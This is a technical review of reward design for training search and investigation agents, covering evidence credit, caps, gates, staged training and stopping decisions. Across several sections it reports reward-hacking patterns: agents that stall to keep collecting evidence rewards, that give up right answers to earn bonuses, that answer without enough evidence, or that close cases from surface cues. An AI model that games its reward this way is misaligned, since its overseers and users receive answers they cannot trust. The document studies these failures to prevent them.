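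OASES needs a right answer for each question and an automatic way to score attempts at it. The test answers are short and make up about 15% of the text the model generates in training. The method's weak points are its scoring rule, which gave a wrong date a third of the credit, and memorization. If the model memorizes the answers to its training questions, it can give them before it searches, and no search will earn a reward. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about probability rewards. A teacher trained directly to make the right answers more probable could memorize them, and would then rate an uninformed agent as well informed.

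### Crediting the whole attempt or one search

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of where evidence credit should go. They built 14,000 questions from facts in Wikidata, each with a supporting passage in Wikipedia, and trained Qwen3-4B on them under 13 conditions. The agent made five attempts at each question, with up to four turns per attempt. The completion reward was the F1 score of its answer.

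One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. An agent could earn credit for finding evidence of who the monarch was, who his father was, and which dynasty the father belonged to. In one attempt, a search found passages for the monarch and the dynasty but not for the link between father and son.

- Coverage counts both facts, for a score of 2/3.
- Coverage with prerequisites counts a fact only when the agent has also found the facts it depends on, so the score is 1/3 until the father turns up.
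- Answer match scores 1 as soon as the text of the right answer appears in any search result. It needs no list of facts, but the same words can appear in an unrelated passage.

A search earns credit only if it raises the score above its previous highest level.

In one set of conditions, Huang and colleagues multiplied an attempt's total evidence score by 0.25, added it to the answer's score, and ran GRPO as usual. In the other set, they left the answer's advantage unchanged. They compared what each search found with what the same-numbered search found in the other attempts, and applied the result, weighted by 0.5, only to the words of that search's query.

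Suppose four attempts at a question all give a wrong answer. In one, the second search finds a required fact and the other searches find nothing. This is the credit within that attempt, before adjusting for query length.

| Part of the attempt | Credit to the whole attempt | Credit to the search |
|---|---|---|
| First search, finds nothing | +1.5 | 0 |
| Second search, finds the fact | +1.5 | +0.75 |
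| Wrong answer | +1.5 | 0 |

Crediting the whole attempt also makes the useless search and the wrong answer more likely, which is the same problem as with attempt B in the investigator's first rollout group. Crediting only the search that found the evidence avoids this.

Huang and colleagues tested the trained agents on 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. With the completion reward alone, the average F1 was 51.25.

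| Evidence | Credit to the whole attempt | Credit to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six versions beat the completion reward alone, and crediting the search was better for each kind of evidence. The best version gained 3.09 points overall and 4.81 on questions that required several linked facts.

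The differences between kinds of evidence are harder to interpret. When the search received the credit, requiring prerequisites lowered the score by 1.4 points. This may be because the rule can credit the wrong search. If the agent finds the dynasty first and the father later, the later search gets credit for both. But in a sample of 7,680 training attempts, this delay occurred in only 21, and the two coverage scores differed at any point in only 310, or 4%. The paper gives a single score for each condition, so the 1.4-point gap and others of similar size may be partly luck. The group also used the benchmarks to make some decisions during development.

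Another test supports the idea that credit has to reach the right search. Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among attempts at the same question, moving them only between searches with the same number. The total credit stayed the same, but the average score fell from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match, which is below the score with no evidence reward. Nearly all of the loss for coverage was on questions that needed several linked facts.

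They also checked whether evidence credit helps mainly when all the answers in a group score the same. These ties are the usual argument for partial credit.

| Groups in which searches get credit | Coverage | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Only groups whose answer scores differ | 54.02 | 52.07 |
| Only groups whose answer scores tie | 52.07 | 51.32 |
| None | 51.25 | 51.25 |

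Almost all of the benefit for coverage remained without the tied groups. In the other groups, credit for a useful search can offset the penalty that search gets when the attempt ends in a wrong answer.

Tied groups may also have provided little training signal here. In a sample of 768 groups from early training runs, 183 had an answer score of zero on every attempt, and the attempts differed in coverage with prerequisites in only 35 of those. When all attempts fail, they often find the same amount of evidence, frequently none, and an evidence reward then cannot rank them either. Restricting credit to some groups also reduced the total amount of credit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ties. This agent already answered many questions correctly, and tied groups could matter more on tasks where successes are very rare.

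Crediting individual searches does not directly teach an agent when to answer. The method compares each search with searches from other attempts, and attempts that have already answered are left out of the comparison. If an agent has read everything that matters and searches again, that search gets negative credit if another attempt found something new on the same turn, and zero credit otherwise.

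### Finding evidence and using it

Huang and colleagues also looked at how the best version improved. They gave the same 1,200 questions to that version and to the agent trained on answers alone. The questions came from a separate set that includes a list of facts for each question.

| | Completion reward only | Coverage, credit to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 27.5% | 32.0% |
| Questions with no required facts found | 616 | 551 |
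| Questions with all required facts found | 142 | 167 |
| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

The second agent found more evidence with almost the same number of searches, so its queries were better. But when both agents had found the same share of the facts, their answers were about equally good. The reward seems to have made the agent better at finding evidence but not much better at using it, as one would expect when credit applies only to the words of a query.

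Huang and colleagues point out a weakness in this comparison. The two agents reached a given level of coverage, say two-thirds, on different questions. If the second agent reached that level on harder questions, it may have become better at using evidence without this showing up in the averages. A fairer test would have both agents answer from the same search results. The test questions also share some evidence with the training questions, so the rise in coverage may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

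On these 1,200 questions, even the better agent found all the facts only 14% of the time and none 46% of the time. It had a great deal to gain from better searches. But an investigator on an almost-solved plateau already finds most of the key records, so a coverage reward can do little to improve it further. Once coverage reaches 100%, the reward is the same whether the investigator names the right cause, blames the wrong part or never answers.

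These experiments also do not show whether crediting the search prevents an agent from stalling, because neither agent had that problem. The agent trained on answers alone left 19 of the 1,200 questions unanswered, and the one trained with the coverage reward left 20.

Answerability comes closer to measuring the use of evidence, since the model has to turn its evidence into an answer to earn any reward. In OASES, the extra training on test answers also gives the model practice at drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. But that practice alone did not raise the average score, and because it always comes with an instruction to answer, the model never has to decide whether it has seen enough.

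## Caps, gates and separate training stages

An agent rewarded for gathering evidence can learn to search well and still have too little reason to answer. Designers have tried to keep this reward from replacing the reward for finishing. Some cap the reward for a failed attempt, some reward evidence only when the answer is right, and some train searching and answering one after the other.

### Why ranking failures below success is not enough

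A cap keeps the reward for any failed attempt below the reward for a successful one. This isn't sufficient, because the investigator can't choose to succeed. It can only choose between stopping, which has a known reward, and trying to answer, which may go wrong.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and stopping with the evidence but no answer earns E, which is less than 1. A wrong answer keeps a fraction k of E. If p is the chance that the answer is right, trying to answer earns p + (1 − p)kE on average. This is more than E only if

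p > E(1 − k)/(1 − kE).

The table gives this threshold for three values of E.

| Reward for stopping with the evidence, E | Wrong answer keeps nothing (k = 0) | Keeps half (k = 0.5) | Keeps everything (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 |

Every failure earns less than a success in all nine cases. Yet with E = 0.5 and k = 0, an investigator with a 40% chance of being right earns more on average by stopping than by answering. A lower cap reduces the threshold (the chance of being right above which answering is better than stopping), but the treatment of wrong answers matters more. If a wrong answer keeps all of the evidence reward, any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile, however high the cap. Penalizing wrong answers raises the threshold, to 0.67 when E = 0.5 and a wrong answer earns a total of −0.5.

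Setting k to 1 means the investigator loses nothing by guessing. It also leaves the problem with ELLA's limit, where a line of inquiry that never solves the case can earn more reward on average than one that sometimes does.

A cap doesn't guarantee that training will discourage failures, either. For example, in a group of eight attempts, two might answer correctly, three might find all the evidence but answer wrongly, and three might find no evidence and answer wrongly. Each failed attempt gets a reward equal to a weight λ, set by the designer, times the share of the evidence it found. These are the advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

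| Weight, λ | Right answer | Wrong answer, all evidence found | Wrong answer, no evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | +0.41 | +0.31 | −0.59 |

With a weight of 0.9, the wrong answers in the middle column are reinforced three-quarters as strongly as the right ones. They score below the right answers, as the cap requires, but still well above the group's average.

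### Capped rewards in practice

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, tested these three weights on a 14-billion-parameter language model that searches the web. They built the training questions from chains of linked Wikipedia entries, replaced names and dates with vague descriptions, and kept a list of the entries behind each question. A failed attempt earned λ times the share of those entries that turned up in its search results. A right answer earned 1. (The printed formula takes the larger of the total and 1, which would give every attempt at least 1, but a cap needs the smaller.)

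| Correct answers on | No bonus (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| The Chinese version of BrowseComp | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 40.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% |

With a weight of 0.9, the average training reward was about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, so failed attempts were earning the bonus. But the share of right answers during training did not differ significantly. All six test scores were lower with the bonus than without it, though several of the gaps could be due to chance.

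The group suggests two reasons. One is that the bonus went to the whole attempt, so the search that found an entry got no clear credit. Huang and colleagues' experiments support this, since crediting the individual search worked better there than crediting the whole attempt. The other possible reason is that the questions were easy enough for the model to learn what it needed from right answers alone.

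The second reason is also plausible because the study used only questions that the model already solved in 25% to 75% of its trial attempts. Even at 25%, a group of eight attempts has only a 10% chance of containing no success, so the bonus could supply a missing signal in only a few groups. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where success is rare. It also cannot show whether the bonus made the model less likely to stop searching and answer on its own, because the tests forced an answer whenever the model was still searching at its text limit.

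Success was rarer in *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to handle customer-service requests while some of its tools failed. Depending on the episode, the right response was to retry, switch to another tool, or pass the request on because no route worked. A failed attempt earned partial credit of up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions it had carried out. Without this credit, every attempt at a given task scored the same for 38% of the training tasks.

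The agent gets partial credit for the actions it completed, regardless of how the attempt ended. An agent that tries once more and fails usually keeps that credit, so k is close to 1. The agent also gets no reward for correctly giving up on an impossible request, because the group worried that this would teach it to give up too early.

Other parts of the formula weaken the cap. A successful attempt loses 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, until its reward reaches 0.3, the most a failure can earn. Both kinds of attempt also lose half or all of their reward for repeating calls, so a success with four or more identical calls can earn nothing, less than a failure with no repetition can earn. The designer would have to apply the cap after all the penalties to keep every failure below every success.

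Training raised the share of held-out tasks the agent completed under tool failures from 20.1% to 26.4%, with almost no change when the tools worked. During training, however, the model also had written advice on recovering from each kind of failure and trained on increasingly difficult scenarios. The main comparisons do not vary the cap, so they don't show whether 0.3 was a good value or how much the partial credit contributed. In a group with no successes, the cap's value may not matter if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, because that removes the scale of the rewards.

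### Paying for good searches only when the answer is right

A gate is a condition, usually a correct final result, that must hold before the agent earns any other reward. With a gate on the evidence reward, an unfinished case earns nothing for evidence. E in the cap formula is then 0, so any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. The drawback is that a group with no successes again gives no signal.

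*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate to train question-answering agents to search only when they need to. The reward depends on whether the agent makes the right decision about searching, not on how much evidence it finds. The agent writes its reasoning in separate steps. To check a step that includes a search, the method gives the model the same query without search results. If the model reaches the same conclusion, the search was unnecessary. To check a step that doesn't include a search, another model looks for errors, and an error means the agent should have searched.

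A right answer in the required format earns 1 plus a weight times the share of steps with neither fault, while a wrong answer in that format earns 0.2 regardless of its steps. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Weight of the bonus | Correct answers | Unnecessary searches, as a share of search steps | Missed searches, as a share of other steps |
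|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 59.6% | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| 0.4 | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 5.2% | 39.0% |

With a weight of 0.2, the bonus made almost no difference to accuracy. With a weight of 0.6, accuracy was 1.6 points below the best setting but 3.2 points above training without the bonus. Wu and colleagues think the larger weight gave too much importance to differences between correct attempts. The model then tended to produce short, cautious plans instead of taking extra steps that might have corrected an error.

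This can happen despite the gate. Suppose an investigator can choose between two routines. The cautious one finds the right cause 60% of the time, with no faulty steps. The more thorough one finds it 70% of the time, but half of its steps are faulty. If a right answer earns 1 plus the gated bonus and a wrong answer earns nothing, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Weight of the bonus | Cautious routine | Thorough routine |
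|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Above 0.4, the investigator earns more reward from the routine that solves fewer cases. The gate withholds the bonus unless the answer is right, but the investigator can still give up some right answers to earn a larger bonus on the rest.

Results also depended on which search faults the bonus counted. When it depended only on avoiding unnecessary searches, accuracy was 58.8%, slightly below training without a bonus, and the rate of missed searches rose to 52.7%. When it depended only on avoiding missed searches, accuracy was 63.3%. Counting both gave the best result. Wu and colleagues report one score per setting, so the peak at 0.4 may be partly chance. However, they also tested the bonus on three other models and with a different training algorithm, and each time it gave a gain of at least 5.1 points over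 training without it.

These models already answered more than half of the questions correctly, so the gate was often open, but an investigator that solves 1% of its cases would rarely receive the bonus.

### Different rules for successful and failed attempts

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes ADMIRE, a method for training agents to operate phone apps from screenshots. ADMIRE gives partial credit to both successful and failed attempts, but calculates it differently for each. After the agent completes a task, a language model turns the attempt into an ordered list of milestones, such as clicking a search button. If the agent later finds a better route, the language model revises the list. An action reaches the next milestone if its description is close enough in meaning to the milestone's, and the agent cannot skip milestones.

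In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward, so detours earn none. In a failed attempt, every step earns a reward equal to the fraction of milestones the attempt reached, and the steps that reached them earn a bonus. If a failed attempt reaches four of five milestones, each of its steps earns 0.8 before weighting, including the mistake that caused the failure. The weight on all milestone rewards shrinks with each pass through the training tasks, so the completion reward gradually dominates.

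On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 32.8% of tasks before training, 39.7% after training with the completion reward alone, and 44.0% after training with ADMIRE. On the 21 hardest tasks, it completed three, two and four respectively (14.3%, 9.5% and 19.0%). These results are too noisy to show that ADMIRE helps most on long tasks.

Zheng and colleagues then changed one part of the reward at a time.

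- Without the reward for overall progress in failed attempts, performance fell more than with any other change.
- With the same progress reward added to successful attempts, performance also fell. They argue that it blurs the credit for the steps that mattered.
- Without the shrinking weight, performance did not fall, and on a second set of phone tasks it rose slightly, to 62.0%.

The first result is hard to reconcile with *InfoAgent*, where a bonus for failed attempts made no clear difference. ADMIRE requires milestones in order and gives separate credit to the steps that reach them, and either feature could explain the difference. But Zheng and colleagues do not describe removing the separate credit, so the cause is uncertain. The third result suggests that a permanent milestone reward did not limit the agent's performance, at least over this length of training.

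ADMIRE also can't give partial credit for failures on a task the agent has never completed, because it extracts milestones from successful attempts. A designer could supply milestones from another source, but the results were weaker. With fixed lists written by people, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 41.4% on AndroidWorld. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 31.0% with milestones from its own successes, 27.6% with fixed lists from the larger model's training, and 26.7% with the completion reward alone.

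### Requiring the evidence before the answer

In the schemes described so far, an agent earns the completion reward for a right answer even if it guessed. A designer can instead require the agent to examine the evidence first. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, describe such a rule for agents that trace faults in databases. In one of their cases, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million, because the system applied the previous day's exchange rates. One agent examines the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table before it identifies the rates as the cause. Another names the same cause after examining only a third of that evidence, but an ordinary completion reward would be the same for both.

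The rule is a reward machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them and for giving reward. It runs alongside the episode and tracks what has happened so far. For the investigator with five key records, the machine's state would be the set of key records read, which has 2⁵, or 32, possible values. Reading a new key record moves the machine to another state. The machine accepts the right cause only if the investigator names it after reading all five records, in any order.

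The hard part is deciding which evidence to require. Kwok and colleagues define the required evidence as the smallest set of observations that distinguishes the true cause from every decoy (a plausible but wrong explanation). A program can derive this set from a map of how the tables depend on one another, so nobody has to write a rule for each case by hand.

An order rule prevents unsupported answers, but it doesn't by itself prevent an agent from stalling when a task is almost solved. The proposed machine also rewards each new piece of required evidence. If the investigator reads all five records and never answers, it keeps those rewards, just as it would with an ordinary evidence reward. The designer still has to choose a cap and decide how much reward the investigator keeps after a wrong answer.

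Kwok and colleagues specified the full machine but did not use it for their reported scores or training, and they left grading with it to future work. Their grader instead measures how much of one known evidence path the agent inspected. They trained with GRPO and gave credit for evidence coverage on correct answers, which is closer to a gate than to an order rule.

On about 500 held-out tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model identified 36.7% of root causes, up from 29.2%. The share of its correct answers that it reached after covering less than half of the evidence path fell from 16.3% to 5.4%. The comparison does not include a model trained with GRPO on correct answers alone, so the evidence credit may not have caused the rise in accuracy.

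The fall in unsupported answers is easier to explain, because if one correct attempt in a group covers the evidence and another does not, the first gets more credit. Smaller models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did not improve in this way. They rarely solved the test fault, and when they did, they nearly always took the same shortcut. A group then has no well-supported success for the update to reinforce.

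In a related experiment, the group repeatedly chose new training tasks that exposed unsupported answers. On a separate test, the 30-billion-parameter model gave 5 correct answers in 128 attempts both before and after this training. The number backed by enough evidence rose from 2 to 4. With so few successes, that increase could be due to chance, and there was no sign that better-supported answers led to more correct ones.

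### Training search first and answers second

A designer can use the two rewards in separate training stages instead of balancing them in every attempt. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, DeSA. In the first stage, an attempt earns 1 if the text of the right answer appears anywhere in its search results and 0 otherwise, whatever answer the agent gives. In the second stage, an attempt earns 1 only if the agent gives the right answer.

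They trained two Qwen2.5 models on ordinary factual questions, with up to four turns per attempt, and tested them on seven question sets. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they also tried a single training stage in which finding the answer and giving it each earned a reward of 0.5.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Average correct | Average without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 33.6% | 35.3% |
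| Both rewards in a single stage | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Search first, then answers (DeSA) | 36.3% | 36.6% |

The third column leaves out Bamboogle, one of the seven datasets, which accounts for much of the gain. Without it, two-stage training leads single-stage training by 0.9 points instead of 1.3. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.8% with DeSA and 39.6% with a reward for right answers only, but Wang and colleagues don't report a single-stage version of it.

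The single-stage reward did not favour stopping without answering. An agent that had found the answer kept its 0.5 even if it then guessed wrong, so k was 1 and answering could only raise its reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mixed reward trained the agent toward conflicting goals, which would make the problem one of learning rather than incentives. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

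The two stages did change different skills. The table follows the 3-billion-parameter model through training, and its figures combine the seven sets differently from the averages above. In a faulty attempt, the agent did not search, repeated a query or made an invalid search.

| | Right answers only | After DeSA's first stage | After DeSA's second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that found the answer | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
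| Attempts that gave the right answer | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |
| Faulty attempts | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |

After the first stage, the model was already better at finding answers than the model trained only on right answers, but much worse at giving them. The second stage closed that gap, and searches became slightly more successful even though they were no longer rewarded directly.

The first stage cannot go on too long. The share of right answers peaked after about 50 updates and then dropped sharply, while the share of attempts that found the answer kept rising. This almost-solved plateau occurred because the reward at this stage did not depend on how well the model answered.

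Wang and colleagues started the second stage from the model saved after 50, 100 and 200 updates. When they switched after the share of right answers had begun to fall, the model needed much more training to recover its ability to answer, and the training was less stable. They recommend switching at the last saved version before that share falls. A designer can therefore use the completion rate to time the switch even while it is not part of the reward.

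In the case with three outcomes, the chance of solving the task rose briefly with partial credit and then fell, so it matters when the designer switches to the completion reward alone. The table shows the results of switching at different times, using the same equation and units of time.

| When the designer switches | Chance of solving at the switch | Further time to reach 50% | Groups of eight with a success at the switch |
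|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | about 60 | 7.7% |
| At the peak | 1.9% | about 40 | 14.2% |
| After the fall | 0.3% | about 170 | 2.4% |

The peak comes after roughly ten units, so a well-timed switch takes about 50 units in all. That is only slightly faster than using the completion reward from the start, but far faster than the 2,000 units it takes if the partial credit stays. A real agent may gain more from the early stage than this comparison of times shows, because it learns only from the successes it produces. A well-timed switch nearly doubles the share of groups that contain a success.

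The first-stage reward also affected the final result. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the reward for any attempt with a faulty search. This reduced faulty attempts at the end of the first stage from 14.6% to 5.1%, but the model also improved more slowly at finding answers. After both stages it averaged 34.7%, slightly below the single-stage model. Another version, which rewarded the share of retrieved documents that contained the answer, averaged 35.4%.

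The three two-stage versions therefore differ by up to 1.6 points, more than the 1.3 points between the best of them and single-stage training. Wang and colleagues report one score for each version and tried only one mixture of the two rewards in a single stage, so a different mixture might have done as well.

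## Teaching an agent when the evidence is enough

Training search and answering in separate stages does not directly teach an agent when to switch from one to the other. In DeSA's second stage, a correct answer gets the same reward after one search as after four. To decide well when to answer, an agent has to compare the answer it could give now with what another search might add. Few developers seem to train this decision directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of systems in which one language model directs several others, found no method that trained the decision to stop among those it covered. Those systems stop after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check confirms that the task is done.

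### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the investigator has narrowed a crash to two equally likely causes, the engine and the fuel. Each record it requests contains one clue, which points to the true cause with probability 0.75 and to the other with probability 0.25. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer, and −0.1 for each request. There is no step limit.

Opposing clues cancel out, so the investigator's confidence depends only on the lead, which is the number of clues for one cause minus the number for the other. A lead of k gives odds of 3ᵏ to 1, so with a lead of two the investigator is 90% sure, whether it has read two clues or ten. *A Simple Geometric Proof* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives a new proof of the classical result that, when the two possibilities mirror each other, no rule does better than answering once the lead reaches a fixed size. The best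 size depends on the penalty for a request relative to the penalty for a mistake.

If p is the chance of being right at a lead of k, the investigator needs an average of 2k(2p − 1) requests to reach that lead. The expected return is 2p − 1 minus the total penalty for those requests. The last two columns add an evidence reward for every request.

| Answers at a lead of | Chance of being right | Average requests | Return with no evidence reward | With 0.05 per request | With 0.1 per request |
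|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 5.6 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 7.8 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Without an evidence reward, the investigator does best by answering at a lead of two. A reward of 0.05 halves the net penalty for a request and moves the best stopping point to a lead of three. At 0.1, the reward cancels the penalty and a higher lead is always better, so the investigator never has a reason to stop. Above 0.1, every request brings it a net gain.

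Accuracy has risen from 90% to 96.4%, but the return under the designer's original penalties has fallen from 0.48 to 0.37. If the extra certainty is worth having, the designer can instead raise the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 3. That also moves the best lead to three, and the investigator still has a reason to stop because each request still carries a penalty of 0.1.

The example also shows how an agent can stop too early. At a lead of one, the next clue either raises the lead to two or brings it back to zero. The expected value of answering after that clue is 0.5, the same as answering now, so an agent that looks only one request ahead sees no benefit in waiting and answers with a 75% chance of being right. An agent that looks two requests ahead can plan to answer if the lead reaches two and to request another clue if it falls to zero, which raises its expected value from 0.5 to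 0.55 after costs.

### Recognising useless results but not stopping

A real agent has no exact odds, but it may still be able to tell whether its searches are finding anything useful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether seven language-model agents act on such judgments. The agents had eight actions to answer questions that required two linked facts. In some runs the search tool had failed, and every result came from an unrelated question. The researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the agent whether each result was useful, so that asking could not affect the run.

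The agents judged 97% to 100% of the failed tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right, so it often knew enough to answer without the tool.

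More detailed instructions did not reliably fix this. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models did answer, but mostly on the last action. With a limit of sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth and roughly doubled their searches without getting more answers right. A written instruction to answer after five useless results worked only partly. A rule in the program that runs the agent worked for every model. Once the agent had judged five results in a row to be useless, the rule removed every action except answering.

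Success with a failed tool rose for every model under this rule. But averaged over six patterns of tool failure, Qwen2.5-7B got 32.8% of questions right when it had access to its limit and 23.7% under the rule. So although the rule makes stopping depend on the evidence, it does not always produce more right answers. It also covers only giving up on a source that provides nothing useful. An investigator on an almost-solved plateau has the opposite problem, because its requests have already produced what it needs.

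### Rewarding the decision to close a case

In their investigator study, Bi and colleagues trained the agent directly on when to close a case. Except for the server failures, the cases come with official reports that record whether investigators determined a cause. The agent should close the case if they did and leave it open if they didn't.

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B closed 81.2% of the cases it should have closed but left open only 18.7% of the cases it should have left open, so it was closing most cases of both kinds. Bi and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 545 example investigations by a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, which could see the official findings. The fine-tuned model left nearly all the undetermined cases open but closed fewer than half of the solvable ones. Without training examples that ended with an open case, the model never left a case open.

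The researchers then compared three rewards for reinforcement learning. All three included the +1 or −1 for the decision about closure. Two also used a judge model, which checked, among other things, whether the written conclusion named the right cause and stayed within the evidence. The judge's score could add or subtract up to 1. In one version this score counted on every attempt, and in the other, gated version it counted only when the decision was right.

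Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates in the middle columns, so an agent gains nothing by closing every case or none. The test included three attempts at each of 64 cases, 23 of which the agent should have closed.

| Training | Solvable cases closed | Undetermined cases left open | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% |
| Decision, plus checklist on every attempt | 17.4% | 95.9% | 56.7% |
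| Decision, plus checklist if the decision was right | 56.5% | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| Decision only | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% |

The second row comes from update 10 and the last two from update 30, so the runs had different amounts of training. Bi and colleagues suspect that the collapse in the second row came from ranking wrong decisions against each other. The gated version is consistent with this, since it gives no marks to wrong decisions and did not collapse. But it gained only 3.8 points over fine-tuning, while the decision reward alone gained 14.1.

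The checklist may also have changed which decision earned more. With the decision reward alone, closing is the better choice whenever the case is more likely than not to be solvable. Suppose the judge gives a typical open answer 0.7 out of 1 and a typical closed answer 0.5, because a closed answer has to commit to a cause and can get more wrong. The reward adds twice the mark, minus 1, which is 0.4 for the open answer and 0 for the closed one. If the marks always count, the agent should close only when the case is more than 60% likely to be solvable. With the gate, the threshold is about 55%.

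Those marks are invented, but the agent learned something that the checklist rewarded. With the checklist on every attempt, the share of answers that overstated the evidence fell from 35% to 19%, and leaving a case open is an easy way to avoid overstating it. A cap would not have prevented the collapse. Apart from format penalties, a right decision earned between 0 and 2 and a wrong one between −2 and 0, so a wrong decision already could never earn more than a right one.

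An earlier version of the reward also gave the agent credit for evidence coverage and for revising its hypotheses well. Bi and colleagues stopped training with it after 17 updates because validation accuracy had not changed and the hypothesis judge was rewarding the agent for not revising its hypotheses.

The way the successful version penalized the agent may also have helped. The agent lost 0.1 for each turn after the sixth, and more for faults such as citing records it had not read. These penalties affected only comparisons between attempts that made the same decision, so a long investigation that rightly closed a case was at no disadvantage against a quick one that left it open. By the end of training, the average investigation had shortened from 5.5 turns to 4.6, and the share that ended without a decision had fallen from 5.2% to zero.

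### Whether closure still follows the evidence

A reward for the decision alone does not depend on the agent's reasons. To test whether the agent relied on the evidence, Bi and colleagues removed the records that supported the conclusion from the 23 solvable test cases. In a control version, they removed the same number of other records. An agent that relies on the evidence should close far fewer cases when the supporting records are missing than in the control version.

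| | Closed with other records removed | Closed with supporting records removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 points |
| After fine-tuning | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 points |
| After training on the decision only | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 points |

After reinforcement learning, the agent still closed three in five cases whose supporting records had been removed. The effect of removing the evidence shrank from 26.1 points to 15.9, and from 23.3 points to 5.0 on 20 cases in which the removed facts did not seem to appear elsewhere in the file. Both comparisons involve few cases, and both 95% intervals for the change reach zero, so the decline is likely but uncertain.

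The agent closed more cases but explained them less well. The share of answers that named the right cause without overstating the evidence fell from 43% to 36%, and from 63% to 50% when scored by a second judge model. The share that discussed the main alternative explanation fell from 38% to 17%. The agent had learned when investigators usually reach a conclusion, and only some of that came from reading the records more carefully.

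The agent could have learned much of the rest from the type of case. In the collection, most investigations by transport and chemical-safety boards determined a cause, while most of those into US aviation accidents and vehicle defects did not. A rule that uses only the source of a case gets 83.0% balanced accuracy, almost the same as the trained agent's 83.3%. Bi and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy within each source, where that rule can score only 50%. The agent's score rose from 60.4% to 74.1%, which is better evidence that it had learned to tell solvable cases from undetermined ones. But the aviation and vehicle groups had only five solvable test cases between them, so a few decisions could change this figure considerably.

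The researchers chose which saved version of the agent to report using a set of cases that included 22 of the 64 test cases. This overlap does not seem to have inflated the agent's score, which was slightly higher on the other 42 cases, at 86.4%. However, the source-only rule gets 98.3% on those 42, because the 22 included nearly all the cases the rule gets wrong. We therefore cannot tell from the 42 cases whether the agent was using the evidence or the source.

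### Agents that answer too early

Training an agent to finish more tasks can also make it finish them too soon. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write user documentation, reports that an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, found that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. Rewarding only right answers does not discourage agents from answering early.

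Sin and colleagues worked on this problem using games where a program can calculate exactly how much the agent's observations reveal about a hidden answer. The program has the rules that link the answer to each observation. After every step, it removes the answers that the observations have ruled out and computes the probability of each remaining answer, which gives the posterior. The researchers treat the evidence as sufficient when one answer has a probability of at least 95%.

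The program can compare the posterior with the list of possible answers the agent writes before each action. If an agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the hidden object, the correct list is cups 2 and 4. A list with only cup 4 is too narrow, even if the object is there, because the agent has seen nothing that rules out cup 2.

When the evidence was insufficient and their own lists still contained several possible answers, the untrained models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Models that wrote no list gave 76% to 87% of their answers too early across all three sets of tasks.

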